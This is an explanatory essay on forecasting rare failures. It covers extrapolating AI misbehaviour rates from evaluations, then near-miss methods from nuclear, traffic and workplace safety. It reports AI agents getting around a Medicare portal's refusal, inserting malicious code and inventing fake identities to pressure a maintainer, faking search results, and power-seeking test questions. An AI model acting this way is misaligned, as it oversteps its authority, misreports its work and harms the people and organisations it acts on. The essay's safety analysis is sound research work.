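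For comparison, Jones and colleagues used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Proxy | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | One exact sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
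| Behaviour frequency, dangerous substances | One key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances | One exact sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | Multiple-choice answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | Multiple-choice answer | 1.05 | 4.10 |

Forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, but 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger evaluations reduced the average error from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to about 1.3 with 1,000.

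The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% they would expect from an unbiased method. The line looks even more cautious under a stricter comparison. About 63% of the time, the highest of n queries exceeds the level that one query in n reaches, so even a forecast of exactly that level would be too low more often than not.

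A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real harm. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the answers that contained the key word anywhere. The average error in worst-query risk was only 0.17. Some of that improvement probably comes from the easier task, because the deployments had at most 10,000 queries and the probabilities were high enough to measure with 100 answers. When no evaluation query had more than a 50% chance of producing the key word but some deployment query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. A developer who looked only at the evaluation's highest value would have missed every such case. This measure is still a proxy for harm, because an answer can contain the key word and be useless.

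### Power-seeking and red-teaming

Developers who build products on a language model give it a system prompt, standing instructions that might, for example, tell it to act as a legal adviser. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts and tested whether any would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a misaligned action. They used 107 multiple-choice questions about whether the model would seek power, avoid shutdown, or copy itself or important information elsewhere. In one question, a government agency asks for help, and the power-seeking option is to write new policies instead of analysing the existing ones.

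The errors in worst-query risk in the table are very small, partly because many of the probabilities were already high. On questions where no system prompt in the evaluation had pushed the probability above 50%, the average error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal method. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers might not match what it does in an open-ended task.

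They also used the forecasts to plan red-teaming. A tester with a fixed budget can buy many queries from a cheap model or a tenth to a hundredth as many from a better one. The forecasts correctly predicted the more productive option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often overall. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two options' outcomes differed by more than two orders of magnitude.

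No experiment tested a forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the evaluation. Jones and colleagues think that going from thousands of queries to billions needs only slightly more extrapolation, because the distance looks short on a logarithmic scale. But such a forecast would extend at least three orders of magnitude further than the longest anyone has checked, and in their red-teaming experiment the overestimates grew as the forecasts extended further.

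### When the forecast errs high and when it errs low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain these errors by dividing them into three parts.

Part of the error is noise from fitting a few points, which usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but its rarity, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,800. For the tenth-highest score, the error is only about 5%. This makes the top scores look more common than they are, so the fitted scores climb too quickly as queries become rarer.

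Another part of the error comes from the shape of the tail. If the true curve bends away from the line, the forecast is too high when scores rise more slowly than the line and too low when they rise faster.

The most dangerous forecasting error occurs when the evaluation misses a rare kind of query that is far more likely than the rest to cause a failure. The fitted line then describes only the ordinary queries, and fitting it more carefully won't reveal the others. Splitting has a similar weakness, since it can miss a failure that begins in an unusual way.

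The conference abstract of this work, under its original title *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes over-prediction as typical and as the safer kind of error. That agrees with the results of Jones and colleagues, but Schwarzer and Niekum found the opposite with real conversations. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, it was about 60 times too low, although the deployment set was only eight times as large as the evaluation set.

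The difference may come from how varied the queries are. In the main test by Jones and colleagues, one model wrote all the queries for a given substance from one set of instructions, so they are probably more alike than the messages of thousands of real users. The more varied queries in deployment are more likely to include rare kinds that a small sample misses.

### Training a model to be predictable

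Schwarzer and Niekum argue that better curve fitting cannot solve this problem, because common queries may carry no information about rare ones. They propose changing the model so that the simple forecast becomes accurate:

1. Split a large set of queries at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set.
2. Fit the line to the highest evaluation scores and measure how far it misses the highest deployment scores.
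3. Adjust the model to reduce the squared error, but block any adjustment that works by raising a query's risk.
4. Repeat with new random splits and many sets of queries, while penalising changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

The restriction in step 3 is essential because, without it, a model can become more predictable by becoming uniformly dangerous. In one trial without it, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

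The main test was a game in which a small language model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the queries were optimised attacks, so an evaluation of 44 queries usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords that the model had not seen in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training and a statistical correction to the forecast each reduced it by a factor of less than six. In a second test, an agent had to cross a grid without falling into traps. The method reduced the error by a factor of 14 in this test, about as much as ordinary training did.

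The factor of 60 overstates how much the training improved forecasting, because the training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude and narrowed the spread of scores. Scores that barely differ are easy to forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this effect in a harder version of the game. The squared error fell by a factor of 185, but after they adjusted for the narrower spread, it was about five times larger than before training. They caution that other adjustments would give different figures.

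Training that limits how far the scores can move gives better evidence for the idea. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, and most of the improvement remained after the adjustment. These gains are modest and come from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The method also requires a deployment-sized set of queries for training, so it is most useful to a developer who will need many forecasts of the same kind. As with any training against a test score, the model may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

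### Changed conditions

Jones and colleagues' forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The distributions can differ because attackers adapt their queries to each model and ordinary users find new uses for it. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in the far tail. When they drew the evaluation queries in the password game only from the mildest kind of attack, the squared error of the forecast for the untrained model rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

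Developers can reduce the mismatch by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. An automated judge then counts how often the new model misbehaves. After release, the company runs the same judge on real traffic to check its forecast.

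The researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 before looking at the results. Across several releases, the rate of disallowed content changed by at least half in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

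The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and then behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues found that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software, rather than from changes in what users asked. They estimate that the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 if the simulation had perfectly copied the real environment.

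Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional evaluation transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

Outside researchers cannot see private conversations, but they can use the public dataset WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 predicted the misbehaviour rates of recent OpenAI models to within roughly a factor of three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for the types of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tool use. People now give models long tasks that hardly anyone attempted in 2023, so the older conversations contain few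 examples of them.

OpenAI has started to publish such estimates in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI estimated rates of disallowed content on a sample that resembled real traffic. In the GPT-5.6 card, it included forecasts from simulated deployment and warned that error rates on its difficult prompts do not represent average traffic.

These estimates come from counting misbehaviour in the simulated conversations, so they cover only types common enough to appear there. If a type of misbehaviour is absent from 100,000 conversations, the 3/n upper bound on its rate is 0.003%, and Williams and colleagues note that even a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million. A developer could extrapolate to rarer misbehaviour by applying the line-fitting method of Jones and colleagues to the simulated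 conversations, but the results on toxic WildChat prompts suggest that such forecasts might often be too low.

### Ten agent runs out of 122

Evaluations of AI agents are often much smaller, because a single run can involve hundreds of steps. In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an *Incident Report* describing 122 runs of one such evaluation, in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

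Ten in 122 is 8.2%, and the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 15%. That interval assumes independent runs, but some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. The average also hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
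| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Even if none of the 122 runs had included an unsanctioned action, the result would have been weak evidence that such actions are rare. Assuming the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate would still be 2.4%, or 240 in every 10,000 runs. For the five models that took no unsanctioned actions, the bound is about 6.6%, even when their runs are pooled as if they came from one model.

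None of these figures is a forecast for ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. These conditions probably raised the rate, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. Other differences could make the rate higher in deployment, where agents may work for longer, have access to more valuable accounts and receive less scrutiny afterwards.

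The models had also changed. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. A long record of harmless runs with the earlier models would have given a reassuringly low bound on the failure rate, but only for models that were no longer being tested.

Extrapolation would not have helped much either. The method of Jones and colleagues needs elicitation probabilities for at least a hundred or so different tasks. AISI's runs used only two simulated networks, so they repeated nearly the same task and gave very little information about how the risk varies between tasks. Running each of 100 tasks 100 times would take 10,000 runs, about 80 times as many as AISI did, and could not measure elicitation probabilities much below 1%.

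## Near misses and small incidents as predictors

A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. Near misses are usually much more common than accidents, so safety engineers in many industries count them and try to estimate how often an accident will follow.

### The basic model

The forecast is a product of two numbers:

accident rate = rate of near misses × chance that a near miss becomes an accident

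If a company has 50 near misses a year and one in 500 becomes an accident, it should expect 50 × 1/500 = 0.1 accidents a year, or one every ten years on average.

The company can measure the yearly number of near misses fairly well, since a count of 50 varies by only about 7 through chance. The chance that a near miss becomes an accident is much harder to measure, because ten years of records would contain about 500 near misses but on average only one accident, with a 37% chance of none. If there were none, the 3/n bound would limit the chance to 0.6% per near miss and the accident rate to 0.3 a year.

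A company that had never counted its near misses would get the same limit. With N near misses and no accidents in T years, the upper bound on the accident rate is

(N/T) · (3/N) = 3/T

and N cancels out. Near misses add something to a record of accident-free years only if the second number comes from another source. Safety managers have taken it from the injury records of many workplaces, nuclear regulators calculate it from a model of the safeguards that still worked, and traffic researchers infer it from how narrowly vehicles missed each other.

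The two numbers must also refer to the same kind of event. If a campaign persuades staff to report twice as many near misses, the formula doubles the forecast even though the system is no more dangerous. The additional reports are probably of milder events, which lowers the second number by an unknown amount.

### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio that safety managers still use. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* summarises it as 300 accidents with no injury and 29 with a minor injury for every one with a major injury. Trainers usually draw it as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

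*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, by Yorio and Moore, separates the claim that many minor accidents occur for each major one from the claim that minor and major accidents have similar causes. Nobody can check Heinrich's figures because his original data are no longer available, and the proportions vary widely between types of accident. But the claim about causes matters more for prevention.

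A factory might have 1,000 slips a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, and ten electrical near misses a year, each with a 1 in 100 chance. The slips account for 0.01 expected deaths a year and the electrical near misses for 0.1. Halving the number of slips would remove almost half of all incidents but less than 5% of the expected deaths.

Michael Taubitz, who was global safety director of General Motors in the late 1980s, told Safety+Health that the hazards behind fatal accidents at the company had nothing to do with those behind sprains and strains, and that senior managers' belief in the accident triangle was "a huge barrier" to changing priorities. Studies of software by Hecht et al. and Yuan et al. similarly found that the most serious failures typically had different causes from the milder ones.

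Heinrich also has defenders, including Bob LoMastro, a safety trainer, who told Safety+Health that critics take Heinrich too literally and forget the big picture. Yorio and Moore's data from more than 25,000 mining establishments give this view some support. Establishments with more of the less severe incidents were more likely to have a death later, though the relationship was weaker for milder incidents. Whether the results formed a triangle depended on how the researchers defined severity.

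Both sides can be right if badly run workplaces have more accidents of every kind. A count of minor injuries would then help an inspector decide which mine to visit, but it would not identify the hazard most likely to kill someone there.

### Precursors to nuclear accidents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates a separate probability for each event instead of applying one ratio to all of them. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, and tries to predict damage to a reactor's core. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure:

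1. Collect the reports that plant operators must file by law when safety equipment fails or something else goes wrong. An initial screening removes about 85% of them.
2. Dismiss further events with simple calculations that assume the worst.
3. For the rest, take the plant's risk model, which lists the sequences of failures that lead to core damage. Change it to match the event, so that whatever failed counts as failed and everything else keeps its ordinary failure probability.
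4. Calculate the probability that core damage would have followed, allowing for repairs that the operators could have made.

If the reactor shut down unexpectedly, for example after losing its outside power, the NRC calculates a conditional core damage probability. If equipment was merely out of order, it calculates the increase in core damage probability over the time the equipment was unavailable. An event is a precursor if the figure is at least 10^-6, and a significant precursor if at least 10^-3. At some plants, the NRC uses a higher threshold for unexpected shutdowns to exclude routine cases.

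Suppose a plant loses its outside power. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails once in 50 attempts, independently of the other. If neither works, the operators have a 95% chance of restoring power in time. The probability of core damage is then 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/20, or 2 × 10^-5. If one generator is out for maintenance when the power fails, the probability is 1/50 × 1/20, or 10^-3, and the same power cut is a significant precursor.

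In February 1996, a transformer fault during a storm cut off outside power to the Catawba 2 reactor, and a breaker kept one emergency generator from supplying its circuit for almost two and a half hours. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 2 × 10^-3.

A few precursors can account for most of the total risk. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), nuclear plant operators filed 165 reports in 2024, and the NRC identified ten precursors, one of them from an inspection. Two of the 74 precursors in the decade to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Preventing half of the other 72 would have cut the count almost in half but the risk by less than a fifth.

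### Checking precursors against risk models

Adding up the probabilities for all precursors and dividing by the number of years that reactors operated gives an estimate of how often core damage should occur.

| Period | Estimated core damage events per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 2.3 × 10^-3 |
| 1980–1981 | 1.6 × 10^-4 |
| 1992–1997 | 1.3 × 10^-5 |

In *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, Sattison (2004) warns against reading trends, such as this apparent decline, from the programme's reports, because the NRC repeatedly changed how it selected and modelled events.

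In the 1990s the NRC compared the precursor total with risk studies of individual plants. Travers (1998) reports in *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives* that the plant studies estimated an average of 6.2 × 10^-5 core damage events per reactor-year, about five times the precursor figure for 1992–1997. He judged that the two figures agreed to within an order of magnitude, but not closely enough to verify the plant studies. The yearly precursor figures varied by a factor of almost 50.

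The precursor total omits some routes to core damage, which makes it too low, and counts some risks twice, which makes it too high. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares simple addition with three other estimators to measure the upward bias. This bias arises, for example, in a system with two pumps that each fail independently once in 100 demands, where an accident requires both to fail. In 10,000 demands, each pump fails about 100 times, and each failure adds 0.01 expected accidents to the total. The total is therefore two expected accidents, but the correct number is one.

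The agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears, because both figures depend on similar models. If the models underestimate how often generators fail together, both figures will be too low. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2016 Annual Report* (2017) says that many people considered such comparisons inappropriate, and it makes none. The accident record can't show whether the figures are accurate either, because even 45 years without core damage at about 100 American reactors would give an upper bound of 7 × 10^-4 per reactor-year, about 50 times the precursor figure for 1992–1997.

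Precursors are better at exposing gaps in a model than at confirming its estimate of total risk. Travers reports that about 15% of the precursors from 1994 to 1996 involved events or conditions that the plant studies had not specifically included. An engineer who learns of a new route to failure can add it to the model, whatever its probability.

### From near-collisions to collisions

Road traffic allows a more direct test, because collisions are common enough to count. Researchers film a junction and measure the time gap between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, where a gap of zero is a collision. They then take the shortest gaps, fit them with the generalized Pareto distribution, which is the standard curve for values beyond a threshold, and extend the curve to zero.

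The result depends heavily on the curve's shape parameter, ξ. Suppose a junction has ten gaps of less than two seconds each day, and the fitted scale is a quarter of a second. A collision is a gap of zero, which is eight times the scale below the two-second threshold, so the chance that a near miss is a collision is (1 + 8ξ)^(−1/ξ).

| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss is a collision | Expected time between collisions |
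|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 × 10^-4 | 10 months |
| −0.05 | 3.7 × 10^-5 | 7.5 years |
| −0.1 | 1.0 × 10^-7 | 2,700 years |

A week of video would contain about 70 near misses, so the standard error of the shape parameter would be about 0.11, which is larger than the whole range in the table.

In an early test, Songchitruksa and Tarko estimated right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights and compared the estimates with crash records (*The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, 2006). At 7 of 12 junctions, the estimate fell within the confidence interval from the records. The result is encouraging, but the test was not strict because such intervals are wide. For example, a junction with four recorded crashes has a 95% interval from about one to ten. The estimates also varied greatly because the observation periods were short.

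Researchers have since tried to make better use of the data. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) deals with how to choose the threshold, and *NsBM-GAT* (2025) combines a model of the largest values in successive periods with a neural network. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) replaces filmed traffic with a simulator based on machine learning. A simulator can produce many more near misses, but simulated drivers may be better or worse than real ones at avoiding collisions.

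Researchers have also applied extreme value models to driverless cars. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025), which models crash risk along a road corridor, cites one application to sensor data from Waymo's cars and another to encounters between driverless cars and pedestrians. These models are attractive because judging driverless cars by deaths alone takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. But a gap that would be dangerous for a human driver may be safe for a driverless car. A driverless car may also hit something its sensors never detected, and a record of narrowly avoided collisions is little help in estimating how often that will happen.

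### What counts as a near miss in software

A practical definition of a near miss in software is an event in which at least one safeguard failed and something else, possibly luck, prevented the harm. Whether anyone notices a near miss depends on how the safeguards are arranged. The 2018 version of the UK flight-plan system would have detected the nonsensical route from Los Angeles and set the plan aside for staff. An engineer who investigated could have found the missing rule, and staff would have had to process only one plan by hand. The 2021 version no longer had that check, so the same plan stopped the system without warning.

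Classification also depends on which accident one wants to prevent. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent was looking for information on Australian health spending during a test when a government portal for Medicare statistics refused it access. The agent got around the refusal and opened both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Officials believe that it reached no personal medical information. The portal held aggregated statistics, not patient records, according to BOL News (*OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*).

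This incident is an accident if the goal is to prevent unauthorised access, but it can be counted as a near miss if the goal is to prevent the theft of medical records. An analyst could then estimate, as nuclear analysts do, how likely the worse outcome was given what had already failed. The agent did not accept a refusal, and the portal's controls did not stop it. The harm was limited largely because of what the portal contained. The estimate therefore depends on the chance that the next system an agent enters in this way will hold something more sensitive, which is unknown.

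### Learning of a precursor in time

A precursor is useful only if someone learns of it before the accident. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the dates for the Medicare case.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the access | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
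| 15 September | The agency informs Australia's cyber-intelligence service | 89 |

The email went to a general mailbox. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the magazine Information Age, describes further delays within the Australian government. If a more harmful event of the same kind occurred at random once a year on average, there would be a 14% chance of one within the first 54 days, before OpenAI knew it had received a warning.

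Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April. So at least one of these warnings took about three months to become public, though the company may have known about it earlier.

Nuclear regulators also learn of many problems late. Of the 99 precursors from 2007 to 2016 that involved faulty equipment or similar conditions, 28 had existed for at least ten years, and 13 of those dated from the plant's construction. But American plants must report such problems once they find them, a rule Sattison says they follow almost completely, and NRC inspectors work at every site. For AI agents, the number of known incidents depends much more on how thoroughly companies search their records and what they choose to publish. OpenAI found the Medicare access while investigating earlier misbehaviour by its models.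 A rise in reported cases could therefore reflect better searching, more agents or more dangerous agents.

### Whether the agent incidents foretell larger ones

Maurice Chiodo, a researcher at Cambridge, called the Medicare case a possible significant escalation compared with other recent incidents, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* on the Ukrainian site bzh.life. The argument for treating it as a precursor is that the same behaviour, looking for a way round a refusal, could do serious harm on a different system, such as a portal that contains medical records. AISI's tests also found unsanctioned actions, so the Medicare case was not the only one of its kind.

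However, the known cases come mostly from tests, some of which were badly configured. Developers can also correct the behaviour after each case, so past incidents may overstate the future rate. The worst failure may also have a different cause from the smaller incidents, as the fatal accidents at General Motors did. For instance, an agent could delete a database because it misunderstood an instruction, without ever having tried to get round a refusal.

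The incidents are convincing evidence that agents sometimes defeat access controls, but they are too few and too selectively reported to give a rate of serious harm. Records of failed attempts would help, because failed attempts should be more common than successful ones. Suppose agents try to get round a refusal in one run in 10,000, succeed in one attempt in 50, and reach something that allows serious harm in one success in 100. The probability of serious harm is then 2 × 10^-8 per run, or an average of one case every 50 days at a million runs a day. These figures are invented, but a company could measure the first two from its own logs. Estimating the third would still require judgement about systems that no agent has yet entered.

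## Whether the largest events give warning

Forecasts based on near misses assume that large events arise in the same way as small ones. Scientists who study earthquakes, market crashes and other extremes have long disagreed about whether that is true. If a large event is a small one that kept growing, it begins like any other small event and gives no warning. If it has a mechanism of its own, someone who understands that mechanism might be able to predict it.

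### Critical states, black swans and dragon-kings

The pessimistic view, that the largest events give no warning, comes from self-organized criticality, a theory that the physicist Per Bak and two colleagues proposed in 1987. In this theory, some systems that slowly take in energy settle into a state in which a small disturbance can set off a response of any size. The sizes of these responses follow a power law. Large and small events start in the same way, so the large ones can't be identified in advance.

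The physicist Didier Sornette accepts that many systems work like this, but argues that some also produce exceptions, which he described in the 2009 paper *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*. A dragon-king is an event that is larger than the power law predicts and comes from a different mechanism. "King" refers to its size, because a king may be far richer than his subjects' wealth would suggest, and "dragon" refers to its separate origin, because a dragon is a different kind of animal. In Sornette's account, the mechanism amplifies events only at special times, and its build-up may be visible beforehand.

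In his 2007 book *The Black Swan*, Nassim Taleb defines a black swan as an event outside normal expectations that has an extreme impact and seems explicable only afterwards. Sornette groups Taleb with Bak because both treat the largest events as unpredictable. A later paper that Sornette co-wrote, *Power law scaling and "Dragon-Kings" in distributions of intraday financial drawdowns* (2014), acknowledges that this grouping is rough. Strictly speaking, an event in the tail of a known power law is not a black swan, because an analyst can calculate how often to expect it.

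Taleb doubts that analysts know the tail well enough to do this. Suppose 100 observations give an estimate of 1 for the power law's exponent α, with a standard error of 0.1. The 95% interval for α runs from about 0.8 to 1.2, so the chance that an event is more than a thousand times the minimum size ranges from about one in 250 to one in 4,000. This range also assumes that the power law continues beyond the data.

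| View | Are the largest events different in kind? | Does the fitted curve give their frequency? | Can anyone see one coming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-organized criticality | No | Yes | No |
| Taleb | Often, in ways nobody has considered | Not reliably | No |
| Sornette | Some are | No, it is too low for dragon-kings | Sometimes |

Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, also object on moral grounds to the view that the largest events give no warning. They call it dangerous because nobody can be held responsible for a catastrophe that was a pure surprise. This objection may be a reason to look for warnings, but it is not evidence that they exist.

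### The sandpile model

Bak's group illustrated the theory with a simulated pile of sand. *Optimization by Self-Organized Criticality* sets out a general version of the rules:

1. Add one grain to a randomly chosen cell.
2. If a cell holds more grains than it has neighbours, it topples and passes one grain to each neighbour.
3. Continue until no cell is over its limit, then add the next grain.

A shallow pile mostly gains grains. Once it is steep, avalanches carry grains over the edge about as fast as new ones arrive, and the avalanche sizes follow a power law. The pile reaches this state without anyone adjusting it, which is why the state is called self-organized. Not all real sandpiles behave this way.

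In a row of four cells, the same beginning can lead to different endings. Each cell has two neighbours, counting the edge as one for the end cells, so it topples when it holds three grains. In both cases below, the new grain lands on the first cell.

| Grains before | Grains afterwards | Cells that toppled |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 4 |

The first two topplings are identical, so someone who watched only the avalanche could not tell at that point whether it would stop or run to the end of the row. An observer who could see the third cell would know before the avalanche began. Unpredictability therefore depends partly on what the observer can measure.

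Experiments with real piles support this. *Avalanche prediction in Self-organized systems* (2008) reports that large avalanches were uncorrelated with each other but followed detectable changes in the pile's internal structure. *Scale Invariant Avalanches* (2011) used the average disorder inside a pile to predict large avalanches with up to 62% success and extra-large ones with up to 64%. It also argues that many systems with power-law avalanches are not in a critical state. If so, the power law alone is a poor reason to call them unpredictable.

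Simulations of sandpiles give mixed results on whether large avalanches can be predicted. According to *Prediction of Large Events in Directed Sandpiles* (2025), earlier studies could predict sufficiently large avalanches in the Manna model, a sandpile with random toppling, but apparently not in Bak's original model. In the piles examined in the 2025 study, where grains move in one direction, large avalanches were partly predictable from the time since the last one, because a large avalanche leaves fewer grains for the next. With another prediction strategy, predictability was lower in larger piles and vanished in the limit of an infinite pile. *Beyond global density in a stochastic sandpile* (2026) considers the spatial arrangement of the grains, as well as their overall density, as a possible source of warning.

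### Sornette's six data sets

Sornette presented six systems in which he believed dragon-kings occur.

| System | Proposed dragon-kings | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| French cities | Paris | A single point, several times larger than the other cities suggest |
| Materials under stress | The final rupture | It releases many times more energy than any earlier crack |
| Stock markets | Crashes | A curve that fits 99% of losing runs does not fit the largest |
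| Simulated turbulence | Intense pulses | Small fluctuations follow the same pattern at every scale, but large ones do not |
| Epileptic seizures | Unusually large seizures | They appeared in 19 rats on a high dose of a convulsant drug, but not in nine on a low dose |
| Earthquakes | Ruptures of an entire fault | Some faults have too many large earthquakes for the power law |

The evidence varies greatly in quality. Paris's history as the capital of a centralised state is a plausible explanation for its unusual size, but one city is not enough evidence to establish a mechanism. The earthquake case is disputed because the excess of large earthquakes may disappear when researchers stop dividing the data by fault.

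The rats provide better evidence because the experimenters changed the suspected cause. Sornette treats a brain, a network of faults or a market as units that each build up tension and release it. Units that differ a lot and interact weakly produce events of all sizes, which follow a power law. When the units are similar and interact strongly, many release together. The drug strengthened the interactions between neurons, and the large seizures appeared, as the theory predicts.

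Sornette measures market losses as drawdowns, which are total losses from a peak to the next low, so that a crash over three days counts as one event. He does this because one large daily fall makes another more likely. The Nasdaq index falls by 10% in a day about once in 1,000 trading days, or four years. If daily falls were independent, three such days in a row would occur once in a billion trading days, or about four million years, but markets have lost 30% in a few days much more often than that.

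The clearest example of useful warning comes from materials. As a carbon-composite pressure tank approaches rupture, small cracks in it emit sound at an accelerating rate. Sornette reports that the European aerospace industry routinely uses a prediction method based on this pattern to assess such structures.

His market forecasts are harder to judge. He presented four recent ones, three of which had ended, and counted those three as successes. But the method predicts the end of a bubble, which may be a crash, a plateau or a slow decline, so success is easier to claim.

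### Testing for events beyond a power law

In a power law, the largest event is often much larger than the second largest. A statistical test has to decide when the gap is too wide to be chance. Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, proposed one called the DK-test:

1. Take the n largest events, divide each by the threshold size and take logarithms. Order the results from largest to smallest as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ.
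2. Multiply each gap by its rank, so that z₁ = x₁ − x₂, z₂ = 2(x₂ − x₃), and so on, ending with zₙ = n · xₙ. Under a power law, every z has the same average, 1/α.
3. Choose r suspected dragon-kings and calculate

T = (average of z₁ to z_r) / (average of z_(r+1) to zₙ)

T should be near 1 under a power law and larger if the suspects are dragon-kings. The exponent α cancels out, so the tester does not need to know it. With one suspect, the probability of a T at least this large by chance is

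(1 + T/(n − 1))^(−(n−1))

Pisarenko and Sornette recommend using only 20 to 30 events and treat a probability below 10% as evidence of a dragon-king. With 20 events, T must exceed 2.45. If α is 1 and the other gaps are typical, the largest event must be almost 12 times the size of the second largest, so the test misses many real dragon-kings. It also flags one pure power law in ten, so an analyst who tests the cities of ten countries has a 65% chance of at least one false dragon-king.

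London narrowly qualified as a dragon-king. The DK-test did not identify it as one when Pisarenko and Sornette compared the largest gap with only the next two to four, but did when they used five or more. Their second test, the U-test, fits a power law to the other cities and estimates how unlikely the suspected dragon-king would be under that law. For London, the probability was 9.8%. For Moscow and St Petersburg, the DK-test found dragon-kings but the U-test did not. Pisarenko and Sornette also chose their suspects by looking at the plots, so a low probability is weaker evidence than it would be if they had named the suspects in advance.

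The main objection is that an apparent dragon-king may only mean that the analyst fitted the wrong curve. To demonstrate this, Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, simulated samples of 1,000 values from a distribution with an ordinary power-law tail. They then fitted a stretched exponential, the type of curve that Sornette and a colleague had used for market losses. The fourth-largest value fell outside the curve's 95% interval in 52% of the samples, although none contained a dragon-king.

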